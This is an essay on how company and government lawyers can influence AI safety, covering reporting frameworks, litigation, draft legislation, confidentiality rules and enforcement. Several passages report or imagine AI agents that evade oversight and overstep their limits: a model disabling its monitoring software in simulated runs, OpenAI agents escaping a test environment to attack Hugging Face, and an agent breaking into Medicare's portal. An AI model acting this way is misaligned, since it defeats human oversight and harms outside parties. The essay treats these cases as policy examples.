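Writing that standard is probably the most useful thing a company lawyer could do about incidents, because a rule with a deadline and a named recipient saves people from arguing during a crisis about when to report and to whom. OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September. An Australian official's email, citing news reports, gives its deadlines as six business days for incidents ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Cases affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", which, according to Tom's Hardware, promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". A lawyer reading that draft should have asked for a number of days. Kwon later told the inquiry that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately.

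### Contracts and lawsuits

Contracts can limit what customers do with a model. A lawyer who must approve each contract can hold up one that lacks the company's standard restrictions. The lawyer advises on whether to give up a restriction to keep an important customer, but that is a business decision.

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's court petition, in which Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The president and the defence secretary responded in February and March 2026 by declaring the company a supply-chain risk to national security, telling all federal agencies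 to stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California judge, who called the government's supporting record "slim", ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and struck down one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, which had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the statute's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority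 thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block uses the contract allowed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No ruling had appeared by early December. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

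Defending the company's commercial interest here also meant defending its limits on use. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes an earlier order in the Washington case, which described the stakes for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That seems too narrow, because if the September ruling stands, any developer that builds limits into a model it sells to the Pentagon risks the same label, whatever its reasons. A cautious lawyer at another developer may then advise dropping the limits. Someone who thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI would see less safety value in the lawsuit.

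It is hard to judge how much credit Anthropic's own lawyers deserve. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists at least seven lawyers from an outside firm, WilmerHale, on its cover. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up the two limits. It is not public whether in-house counsel wrote the limits, urged him to keep them or simply managed the outside firm.

In most lawsuits, the developer's interest and safety will be less closely aligned. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and a litigator at OpenAI would have to oppose that request competently even if they privately agreed with it. The defence can also burden critics, as OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits did. The litigator can refuse to hide evidence or mislead the judge. The client decides whether to settle, but the litigator can recommend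 a settlement that changes the product, and that advice has some weight because they have read the documents a jury would see.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A developer's lawyers also help shape the rules the company will later have to follow. Executives choose which bills to support, but lawyers can advise them and refuse to put false statements in a submission. Lawyers may have more influence through drafting, where a few words determine who must prove what before a regulator can act.

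Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The catastrophe would have to result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that only Commerce could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and that no other federal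 agency could suspend one. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Critics objected at once. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the draft had stronger limits on state law and weaker enforcement than the House's FRONTIER Act. He thought Anthropic was more worried that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. He also quoted Ketan Ramakrishnan, who called the draft "astonishingly bad".

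Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more positive. He called it "pretty reasonable" and preferred its terms on auditors' access to information. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write detailed rules, at a time when political support for regulation had grown.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The exchange covered four main points:

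- **State law.** Cimino said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in return for a stronger national standard, and that the draft left states their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong federal standard.
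- **Blocking a model.** Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace or chemical dangers, while guarding against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should halt the model first and argue afterwards.
- **Risk thresholds.** Cimino said the company had copied them from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz objected that they would not have caught OpenAI's agents attacking the AI company Hugging Face in July.
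- **Lessons from the summer.** Cimino pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model and would require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Mowshowitz called the power over internal use a big improvement but still thought the bill weaker overall.

According to Cimino, this bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which answers part of the objection about thresholds. That attack alone still would not have allowed the government to block the model.

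The objection about state law is harder to answer. Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. A year later, the company wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". A draft that gives up state audit rules in exchange for a high bar on federal action fits poorly with that position. Cimino's promise to revise the text suggests the company saw some of the problem.

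Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the clause on who may halt a model, because Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock noted that a person who took safety seriously might still want to limit a power that a president could use against a company he disliked. Both motives would produce the same clause, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

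Cimino described the draft as a "translation" of the company's policy proposals into legislative language. Lawyers commonly do such translation, but Anthropic has not said who did it or whether anyone argued for a lower burden of proof.

### Studies of general counsel

There are too few AI cases, and too little public information about them, to show how often a company lawyer changes anything. Researchers have studied this across many companies in other industries, but mostly in financial matters.

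In *Executive Lawyers* (2016), Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu studied lawyers in top management. In their data, 44% of corporations had at least one. When companies hired a lawyer into an executive post, compliance breaches fell by 50% and monitoring breaches by 32%, relative to companies that didn't over the same period. The identity of the lawyer explained an estimated half as much of the variation in such outcomes between companies as the identity of the chief executive. However, a company that has already decided to clean up may hire a lawyer as part of the effort, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The effect was also weaker for lawyers whose pay rewarded them heavily for the company's growth, which is relevant to AI developers because they pay their lawyers partly in equity.

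*Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam, 2015) found that companies with highly paid general counsel had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting, but seemed to avoid violating accounting rules outright. Good lawyers may help a company go up to the legal limit without crossing it, or aggressive companies may pay more for good lawyers. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that runs every test its framework lists but ignores a danger the framework omits.

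*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (2011), by Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor, reports the most encouraging result. They read companies' policies on when executives and directors may trade the company's shares, and examined the trades. Where the general counsel had to approve each trade, insiders made substantially smaller profits, and their trades revealed less about future earnings. Stricter companies may be more likely to adopt such a rule, so the comparison doesn't prove that the approval caused the difference. But it fits the idea that lawyers have more effect when a specific act cannot go ahead without them. A developer could adopt a similar rule by requiring counsel to confirm in writing, before release, that every test in the framework is complete.

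The analogy has limits. Insider trading is a crime with fairly settled rules, and an executive who commits it can go to prison. The law on releasing a risky model is new and undeveloped, so a lawyer with the same power of approval would have weaker grounds for refusing.

### General Motors

Lawyers can also know about a lethal danger for years and fail to get it fixed. General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling them in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first learned of the stalling. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

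GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken so long to deal with a defect that kept airbags from opening. His 2014 report describes in-house lawyers who handled repeated claims about the airbags. From 2010, outside counsel warned them that a jury might award punitive damages. In 2011 the lawyers raised the problem with engineers, who opened an investigation, but it made little progress for more than two years and the legal staff did not press the engineers to resolve it. Meanwhile the lawyers settled cases, and settlements below $5 million did not need the general counsel's approval. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, said he first heard about the defect in February 2014. GM dismissed 15 employees, several of them lawyers.

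The lawyers already treated the danger as a legal risk, but they estimated the cost of each claim separately and settled claims without getting the switches fixed. Turning a safety concern into a legal cost can persuade executives to act, but it can also make a deadly defect look affordable.

Some GM employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A legal department that worries mainly about what plaintiffs might read can leave engineers with less evidence of a pattern.

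The report's account of the staff lawyers is damning, though it may be gentle on senior people, since the board was paying for the investigation and Valukas's firm had worked for GM before. Millikin later required his lawyers to bring him any case involving a death or serious injury before it settled or went to trial. A developer that receives claims about injuries from its chatbot could do the same and also send each claim to its safety researchers.

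### Whether legal work mainly makes the developer stronger

Even if all of this is true, the litigator might still be right to refuse the developer's offer. Much of a company lawyer's work helps the company raise money, obtain training data, sign customers and win lawsuits. If that work helps the company build something dangerous faster, occasionally arguing for safety in a release review may not make up for it.

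80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) favours roles aimed directly at catastrophic risk: safety research, some governance research and advocacy, information security, and work on the policies and processes for releasing models safely. 80,000 Hours thinks such work can reduce risk even at a company that makes things worse overall. Most other jobs, including those in business, fundraising, sales and operations, mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards more powerful AI, so the organisation advises avoiding them unless one trusts the company's leadership enough to want the company to succeed.

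Neither list includes lawyers. Judged by what they do all day, their jobs fall on both sides:

| Legal work | Closest category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reporting | Risk-reducing | The lawyer may write duties as narrowly as the law allows |
| Reviewing documents on a model's dangers | Mostly risk-reducing | A review may change the wording and leave the model alone |
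| Drafting bills and comments on rules | Risk-reducing if the position is good | The company is helping to write its own rules |
| Responding to government investigations | Could be either | The lawyer may speed up a fix or wear down the regulator |
| Copyright, financing and commercial disputes | General business | A few contracts and cases, like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, protect limits on use |

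80,000 Hours warns that companies have a conflict of interest when they shape bills and other policy that will govern them and their competitors. 80,000 Hours also has a connection to Anthropic, because a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

The objection is weakest for the regulatory counsel who runs a safety framework. That lawyer helps the company, since a credible framework reassures customers and legislators, but the work is still worth doing if the company would have built the model regardless. The case for commercial and copyright work depends almost entirely on whether the developer is safer than its rivals, which is hard for a job applicant to judge. 80,000 Hours recommends giving more weight to costly actions, such as large investments and corporate deals, than to what employees say.

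A lawyer in a general role might come across something that matters, as GM's litigators did. 80,000 Hours thinks employees can sometimes act as a company's conscience, and that criticism carries more weight from someone very good at the job, but that this should not be a big reason to join. The objection mostly holds for the litigator choosing among three offers, because the developer's litigation post consists largely of commercial and intellectual-property disputes. A safety-motivated lawyer who wants to work there should try to get the regulatory job instead, even if someone else may do it nearly as well.

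## What a company lawyer may do when a warning is ignored

Suppose the litigator joins a developer in San Francisco as in-house counsel. The company plans to let a new model run research experiments on its own servers with little supervision. Its safety staff call the plan dangerous because in several simulated runs the model switched off the software that monitors it. They estimate a 2% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. The head of research has read the results and intends to start on Monday.

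No statute clearly forbids this internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, but this company promises in its framework only to "assess and manage" the risk, and the tests arguably count as an assessment. Internal use can still harm people outside the company. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was doing an internal research task.

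### From advice to the board

The lawyer starts with advice, which under Rule 2.1 can include telling the head of research that the plan is reckless. The lawyer can also point out that SB 53 requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, usually every three months. The company will therefore soon have to describe those assessments truthfully, perhaps after something has gone wrong.

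If that fails, the litigator can report up, which means going to the general counsel, then the chief executive, then the board. Rule 1.13(b) requires this when a lawyer knows that someone is breaching a legal obligation to the company, or breaking the law in a way that others could blame on the company, and that substantial injury to the company is likely. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client* lists the violation and the injury as separate elements, so a lawful plan doesn't trigger the duty, however much harm it may cause.

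The missing violation might be a breach of company law. Directors and executives owe the company a duty of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people and whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. If the head of research is hiding the test results from the board, the litigator can plausibly treat that as a breach. But oversight claims require bad faith, and an executive who tells the board about a lawful risk before taking it probably hasn't breached any duty.

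The litigator may go to the board anyway. According to the comments on California's version of the rule, in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship*, a lawyer must ordinarily accept the company's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk", but may refer any sufficiently important matter to the company's highest authority. This doesn't breach confidentiality, because the information stays within the company, which is the client.

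A company's highest authority is ordinarily its board, according to a comment published by the D.C. Bar. Anthropic's structure makes this slightly more complicated. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote. An Anthropic lawyer should take the warning to the directors. Warning the trustees as well would be riskier, since they choose directors but don't run the company.

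The duty to report up becomes much clearer if the head of research tells the litigator to leave the results out of the next summary to the state. Hinshaw's *Joanna Storey Authors BASF Blog Post* (2020) gives Storey's view that an instruction to "bury the evidence" probably requires a California lawyer to report up. The state's old rule only permitted it. The litigator also couldn't draft the misleading summary, because California bars lawyers from assisting any violation of law, not only crime and fraud.

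### Telling someone outside

Suppose the board hears the warning and votes to go ahead. The litigator now wants to call the attorney general, which would be reporting out. Rule 1.6 is an obstacle because it imposes a duty of confidentiality, which applies no matter who supplied the information. Lockyer and Da Vigo, writing as California's attorney general and his deputy, described this duty as much broader than attorney-client privilege. The test results and the board's vote can therefore be confidential even if no privilege protects them.

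The Model Rules have two exceptions that might help. One, Rule 1.13(c), applies when the organization's highest authority insists on or fails to address something that is "clearly a violation of law", and the lawyer reasonably believes the violation is "reasonably certain to result in substantial injury to the organization" (quoted from Nebraska's version, published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch). The litigator does not meet the first condition. According to the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2022), the exception also does not cover a lawyer whom the company hired to investigate the alleged violation or to defend the company against a claim arising from it.

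Rule 1.6(b)(1) permits a lawyer to reveal what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if no one has broken the law. Under this rule, the litigator may speak about a 2% risk of such harm only if it counts as "reasonably certain".

### Whether a 2% risk can be "reasonably certain"

The ordinary meaning is against the litigator. A 2% chance of disaster is a 98% chance that nobody dies.

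Under the official comment's broader definition, harm is reasonably certain if it is imminent, or if there is a "present and substantial threat" that a person will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. For example, if a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply, the lawyer may warn the authorities even though nobody knows who will fall ill.

If 10,000 people drink that water and each has a 2% chance of dying, about 200 will die. A 2% chance of an accident that kills all 10,000 also means 200 expected deaths. But some deaths in the town are practically certain, while the accident probably won't happen. On a narrow reading of the rule, that difference means the litigator must keep quiet. On a broad reading, a threat can be substantial because of its size as well as its probability. It would be strange for a rule based on the value of life to allow a warning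 about one likely death but forbid a warning about a risk with 200 expected deaths.

The narrow reading seems to fit the rule better, because the drafters could have written "substantial risk of death" but chose stronger words. The broad reading would also let lawyers for airlines and drug makers disclose many ordinary risks. The litigator's case would be much stronger if the staff put the risk at one in three, or had seen the model attack real systems. With a 2% estimate based on the staff's judgment, the litigator would be risking their law licence on an untested argument.

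The litigator would also have to believe that disclosure could prevent the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course. A call to either might embarrass the company into waiting, but the litigator couldn't count on it.

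### California and New York

Most developers are in California, where the exceptions are narrower.

| Rules | To prevent death or serious injury | When the board insists on breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rules | Lawyer may disclose if the harm is "reasonably certain" | Lawyer may disclose if the violation is clear and reasonably certain to injure the company substantially |
| New York | Same as the Model Rules | Lawyer may disclose only under another exception |
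| California | Lawyer may disclose only to prevent a criminal act likely to cause the harm | No separate exception |

California requires a lower probability of harm than the Model Rules do. The harm need only be "likely", and it need not be imminent. But the exception applies only to criminal acts, and running a risky model on the company's own servers isn't obviously a crime. Even if a prosecutor called it criminal negligence, a 2% risk hardly makes deaths likely. Where the exception applies, the lawyer must first, if reasonable, try to talk the client out of the act and warn that disclosure is possible. The lawyer may then reveal only what is needed to prevent the act, and may do so anonymously.

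New York also lets lawyers disclose confidential information to prevent a client from committing any crime, including a nonviolent one. Knowingly filing a false document with the state can be a crime there, so a New York lawyer might be allowed to disclose a developer's plan to file a false incident report under the RAISE Act. This exception wouldn't help with Monday's experiment. The litigator also can't choose New York's more permissive rules, because California's rules generally govern in-house lawyers who practise in California.

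None of these exceptions requires a lawyer to disclose anything.

### Resigning

California's rules let the litigator withdraw if the company freely agrees, and few companies would insist on keeping an in-house lawyer who wanted to go. Unlike the Model Rules, California's rules don't list fundamental disagreement as a ground for withdrawal. A lawyer must withdraw if staying would mean breaking the professional rules, for example by drafting the misleading summary.

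Resigning ends the litigator's part in the plan but may do nothing to stop it, and the litigator must still keep the company's secrets. They can tell the directors frankly why they are leaving. If the company fired them for making a report that Rule 1.13 required, they must make sure the board knows about the firing. They can tell everyone else little more than that they have left.

Before deciding what to do, a company lawyer whose warning has been ignored should hire a lawyer of their own. The Model Rules expressly allow a lawyer to reveal confidential information to get advice on complying with the rules. California's Rule 1.6 has no such clause, so a lawyer there may need to describe the problem in general terms.

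### Companies with public shareholders

Federal rules give some company lawyers another place to take a warning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued these rules, known as Part 205, in 2003 after the Enron accounting scandal. They cover a company once it has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public (SEC, 2012).

Several developers now qualify. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, and it closed its offering on 20 November. OpenAI had not yet gone public when AP reported in October on calls by OpenAI and Anthropic for slower AI development.

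Part 205 binds only lawyers who deal with the SEC or advise on securities law for documents that will go to it. The litigator would be covered, for example, by advising on whether the annual report must mention the test results. A covered lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation must tell the chief legal officer at once. If the officer doesn't respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must report the evidence to the board's audit committee, or to other independent directors if there is no such committee. A junior lawyer can comply by telling a supervising lawyer. The violations include breaches of securities law and fiduciary duty, and "similar" breaches of other federal or state law, which might or might not include breaches of SB 53.

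The lawyer may also tell the SEC, without the company's consent, what is necessary to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause investors or the company substantial financial injury. If the annual report falsely claimed that no model ran internally until it had passed every safety test, the lawyer could tell the SEC. But the lawyer would be reporting the danger only as a reason investors might lose money. Part 205 overrides conflicting state rules, and according to FindLaw's *Sanctions and discipline*, a lawyer who complies with it in good faith is protected from discipline under inconsistent state rules.

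### Suing after dismissal

The company may fire the litigator for going to the board. Employees in most states can sue an employer who fires them for a reason that violates public policy, but courts have hesitated to let lawyers do so.

The case most like this one is that of Roger Balla, in-house counsel at Gambro, an Illinois distributor of kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 he told Gambro's president to reject a shipment of dialysers that did not meet federal requirements. When the company decided to sell them anyway, he said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale, and Gambro fired him. He then reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized it.

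In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Balla could not sue over his firing. Illinois already required lawyers to reveal what was necessary to stop a client from causing death or serious injury, so the court thought they needed no further encouragement. It also feared that companies would become less candid with their lawyers. The ruling left Balla to bear the financial loss from obeying a rule that protected patients.

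California's Supreme Court took a different approach in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994), allowing in-house lawyers to sue if their employer fired them for doing what a professional rule required. They can also sue if a non-lawyer could have done so over the same conduct and a statute or ethics rule specifically allowed the lawyer to depart from confidentiality. They must prove the case without breaching privilege. Judges can seal documents or limit who sees them, but must dismiss the suit if such measures can't protect privileged information.

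A litigator fired for telling the board about the misleading summary would have a good claim against the company. The claim would be weaker if the litigator had been fired for warning the board about a lawful but dangerous experiment, because that warning would have been optional.

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the California company Bio-Rad Laboratories, told the board's audit committee that he suspected breaches of the federal law against foreign bribery. Bio-Rad fired him in June 2013. Judge Bennett's appeal opinion records an $11 million verdict in his favour. Willkie's *Federal court affirms bulk of whistleblower retaliation award* (2019) reports that the court upheld about $8 million of it, which rested on California public policy. The court threw out almost $3 million because, as National Law Review explains, Wadler had not gone to the SEC before Bio-Rad fired him. It also sent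 one federal claim back because of flawed jury instructions.

Wadler's use of evidence is harder for other lawyers to repeat. The trial judge let him use privileged material that was reasonably necessary to his case. According to Zuckerman Spaeder, the judge could do so because Wadler's federal claim did not depend on California's stricter law. The appeals court did not address the ruling. Bio-Rad's own conduct also helped Wadler to an unusual degree. The Bar Association of San Francisco notes that the company had relied on its lawyers' communications when defending itself to government investigators, and did not try to keep most of the material out of the public record. An AI developer that protected its privileged material more carefully would be much harder to sue.

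### Whether SB 53 protects lawyers

SB 53 gives some employees a claim even when the company has broken no law. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to FindLaw. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

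Another FindLaw page defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI considers the boundary unclear but thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Regulatory counsel who runs the safety framework has a good argument for being covered, while a litigator who defends copyright suits has almost none.

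SB 53 has no clause on lawyers, so it is harder to say whether it also overrides their duty of confidentiality. California's general whistleblower law, also on FindLaw, excludes breaches of attorney-client privilege. SB 53's whistleblower section refers to that law several times but has no such exclusion. The comments to California's confidentiality rule also recognise disclosures that "other law" authorises.

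The argument that SB 53 does not permit lawyers to disclose client confidences seems stronger. The law stops a developer from firing someone for a disclosure, but it does not authorise the disclosure or stop the State Bar from disciplining a lawyer who makes it. Lawyers' duty of confidentiality, with its exception for deadly crimes, is in a separate statute, and courts are reluctant to find that a later law repealed an earlier one without saying so. A lawyer who gave the test results to the attorney general might therefore keep the job but lose the licence to practise. SB 53 is less than a year old, so courts have had little chance to decide the question.

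The statute could help a lawyer who reports a danger inside the company, which breaches no confidence. It protects a covered employee who warns a person with authority over them, even if the danger breaks no law, the situation in which the *General Dynamics* claim was weakest. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports made through it with officers and directors every quarter.

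### An engineer with the same results

The engineer who ran the tests is freer to report the results than the lawyer who read them. An engineer's duty of secrecy comes mainly from contract and trade-secret law, and SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. The engineer could probably take the results to the attorney general, and no licensing body could end their career for doing so.

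The engineer still takes risks. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect a disclosure to the press. Federal trade-secret law has an exception for whistleblowers, but Charlie Bullock explained in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that it covers only reports of illegal conduct. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and blamed "fear and unclear rules" for holding back safety work. OpenAI told AP that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

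The lawyer can't solve the problem by nudging the engineer to make the report, because Rule 8.4(a) forbids breaking the rules through someone else. If an engineer asks for advice, counsel needs to tell them that the company's lawyer is not their lawyer. But counsel can make sure employees receive the notice of their rights that SB 53 requires, and can tell executives not to punish a protected report. The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees may avoid an internal reporting channel run by the legal team, whose duty is to the company. A safety-motivated lawyer could argue for putting someone else in charge of it.

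### The case for strict confidentiality

The comments to California's rule defend confidentiality partly as a way to prevent wrongdoing. Clients who trust a lawyer will disclose embarrassing facts, the lawyer can then advise against breaking the law, and almost all clients follow the advice. The litigator heard about Monday's plan because people at the company talked freely. If lawyers could call the attorney general whenever a test result alarmed them, the head of research might leave them out of the next meeting, and then nobody there would bring up the report due to the state.

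The claim that almost all clients follow advice rests on lawyers' own experience, which is weak evidence. Some states have gone much further without any obvious collapse in candour. New Jersey requires lawyers to warn the authorities about a client's illegal act if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, and companies there still consult lawyers. Fred Zacharias surveyed lawyers and clients in one New York county for *Rethinking Confidentiality* (1989) and found that many lawyers did not routinely explain the duty of confidentiality, so their clients can't have been relying on its exact limits. A developer's executives know the rules far better and would probably react more to a change.

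Even so, an exception for credible risks of mass death would affect few conversations, and the company would still need lawyers' help to comply with SB 53. California's current rule is hard to defend even by its own logic, since it lets a lawyer reveal a plan for one serious assault but not a lawful experiment that might kill thousands.

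## How a government lawyer affects safety

A company lawyer usually has to keep alarming test results secret, but a lawyer in an attorney general's office can order the company to hand them over and then ask a judge to make it test more safely. Other government lawyers write the rules that developers have to follow. Staff lawyers in both jobs have considerable influence over details, but their elected or appointed superiors choose the aims and may decide to weaken safety law.

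### Writing a rule

Legislators tend to agree on a general goal, such as having developers report serious accidents. The lawyer drafting the bill then has to settle who must report, what counts as serious, how soon the report is due and who receives it. California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

A reportable accident was harder to define. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack injured nobody, so that part of the definition doesn't cover it. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and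 the behaviour must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company lawyer could argue at length about either point.

A drafter could instead have required a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and a company could apply it quickly. But it would also cover an agent that gets past a newspaper's paywall, and a state office that received thousands of such reports might miss a serious one. The drafter would probably need an engineer's help to find a condition that excludes trivial cases and that a developer can't easily avoid.

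Legislatures leave many of these details to agencies. The lawyers who write New York's rules under the RAISE Act, for example, will normally have to publish a proposal, take comments for at least 60 days, respond to them and adopt a final text. Businesses have an advantage at this stage. Jason and Susan Yackee studied 40 fairly obscure federal rules for *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that businesses sent more than half of the comments, and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. Businesses may have sent better comments, but an agency lawyer who can tell real technical problems from those a company claims because it suits them could still make a difference.

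Federal drafters can rely less on vague wording since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what it means. If Congress wants an agency to set and update a threshold for dangerous models, the bill's drafter should give the agency that power explicitly.

The European Union relies more on guidance. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a company could read as almost any period. Independent experts, working with the EU's AI Office, wrote a 2025 code of practice that sets deadlines of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply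 with the Act in another adequate way. A lawyer who gets a specific deadline into guidance may change what companies do in a crisis more than one who improves the wording of the statute.

### From a complaint to a court order

An enforcement case can start with an angry customer, a tip from an employee or, as with Hugging Face, a public announcement. The states' first moves took little effort. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that pressed OpenAI to provide an explanation, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. OpenAI was free to ignore these requests. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena, which a court can enforce, in *Attorney General Marshall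 Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

Writing a good subpoena takes technical knowledge. A demand for "all documents about safety" can lead to months of argument over what it covers. A lawyer who understood the system would ask for records of every outgoing connection from the test environment, every alert from the monitoring software, and the name of the person, if any, who read each alert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

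The lawyer then needs a theory of liability, an account of which law the company broke and how. To show deception, the lawyer must find a misleading statement and compare it with what the company was doing at the time. To show that the company's conduct endangered the public, the lawyer needs evidence about the danger and about what a careful company would have done. The choice of theory affects the remedy, because a company can correct a false claim without changing its tests.

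Many cases end in a settlement, as when the attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. The lawyers who negotiate a settlement have to specify what the company must do, because a judge can't easily punish it for failing to "test responsibly". They could require a test environment with no route to the internet, a person on duty with power to shut down a test, and reports to an outside assessor.

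Somebody then has to check for years whether the company obeys. In 2011, Twitter accepted a 20-year order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, over lax security. In 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking the order by targeting ads with phone numbers that people had given for security. Later that year its new owner, Elon Musk, told staff to give outside journalists wide access to internal systems. According to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair to Congress, employees worried about breaching the order and limited that access to protect users' data. So although the order didn't prevent the misuse of phone numbers, it probably helped to prevent a second violation. It also gave employees a reason to refuse, which company lawyers often lack.

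### California's case against OpenAI

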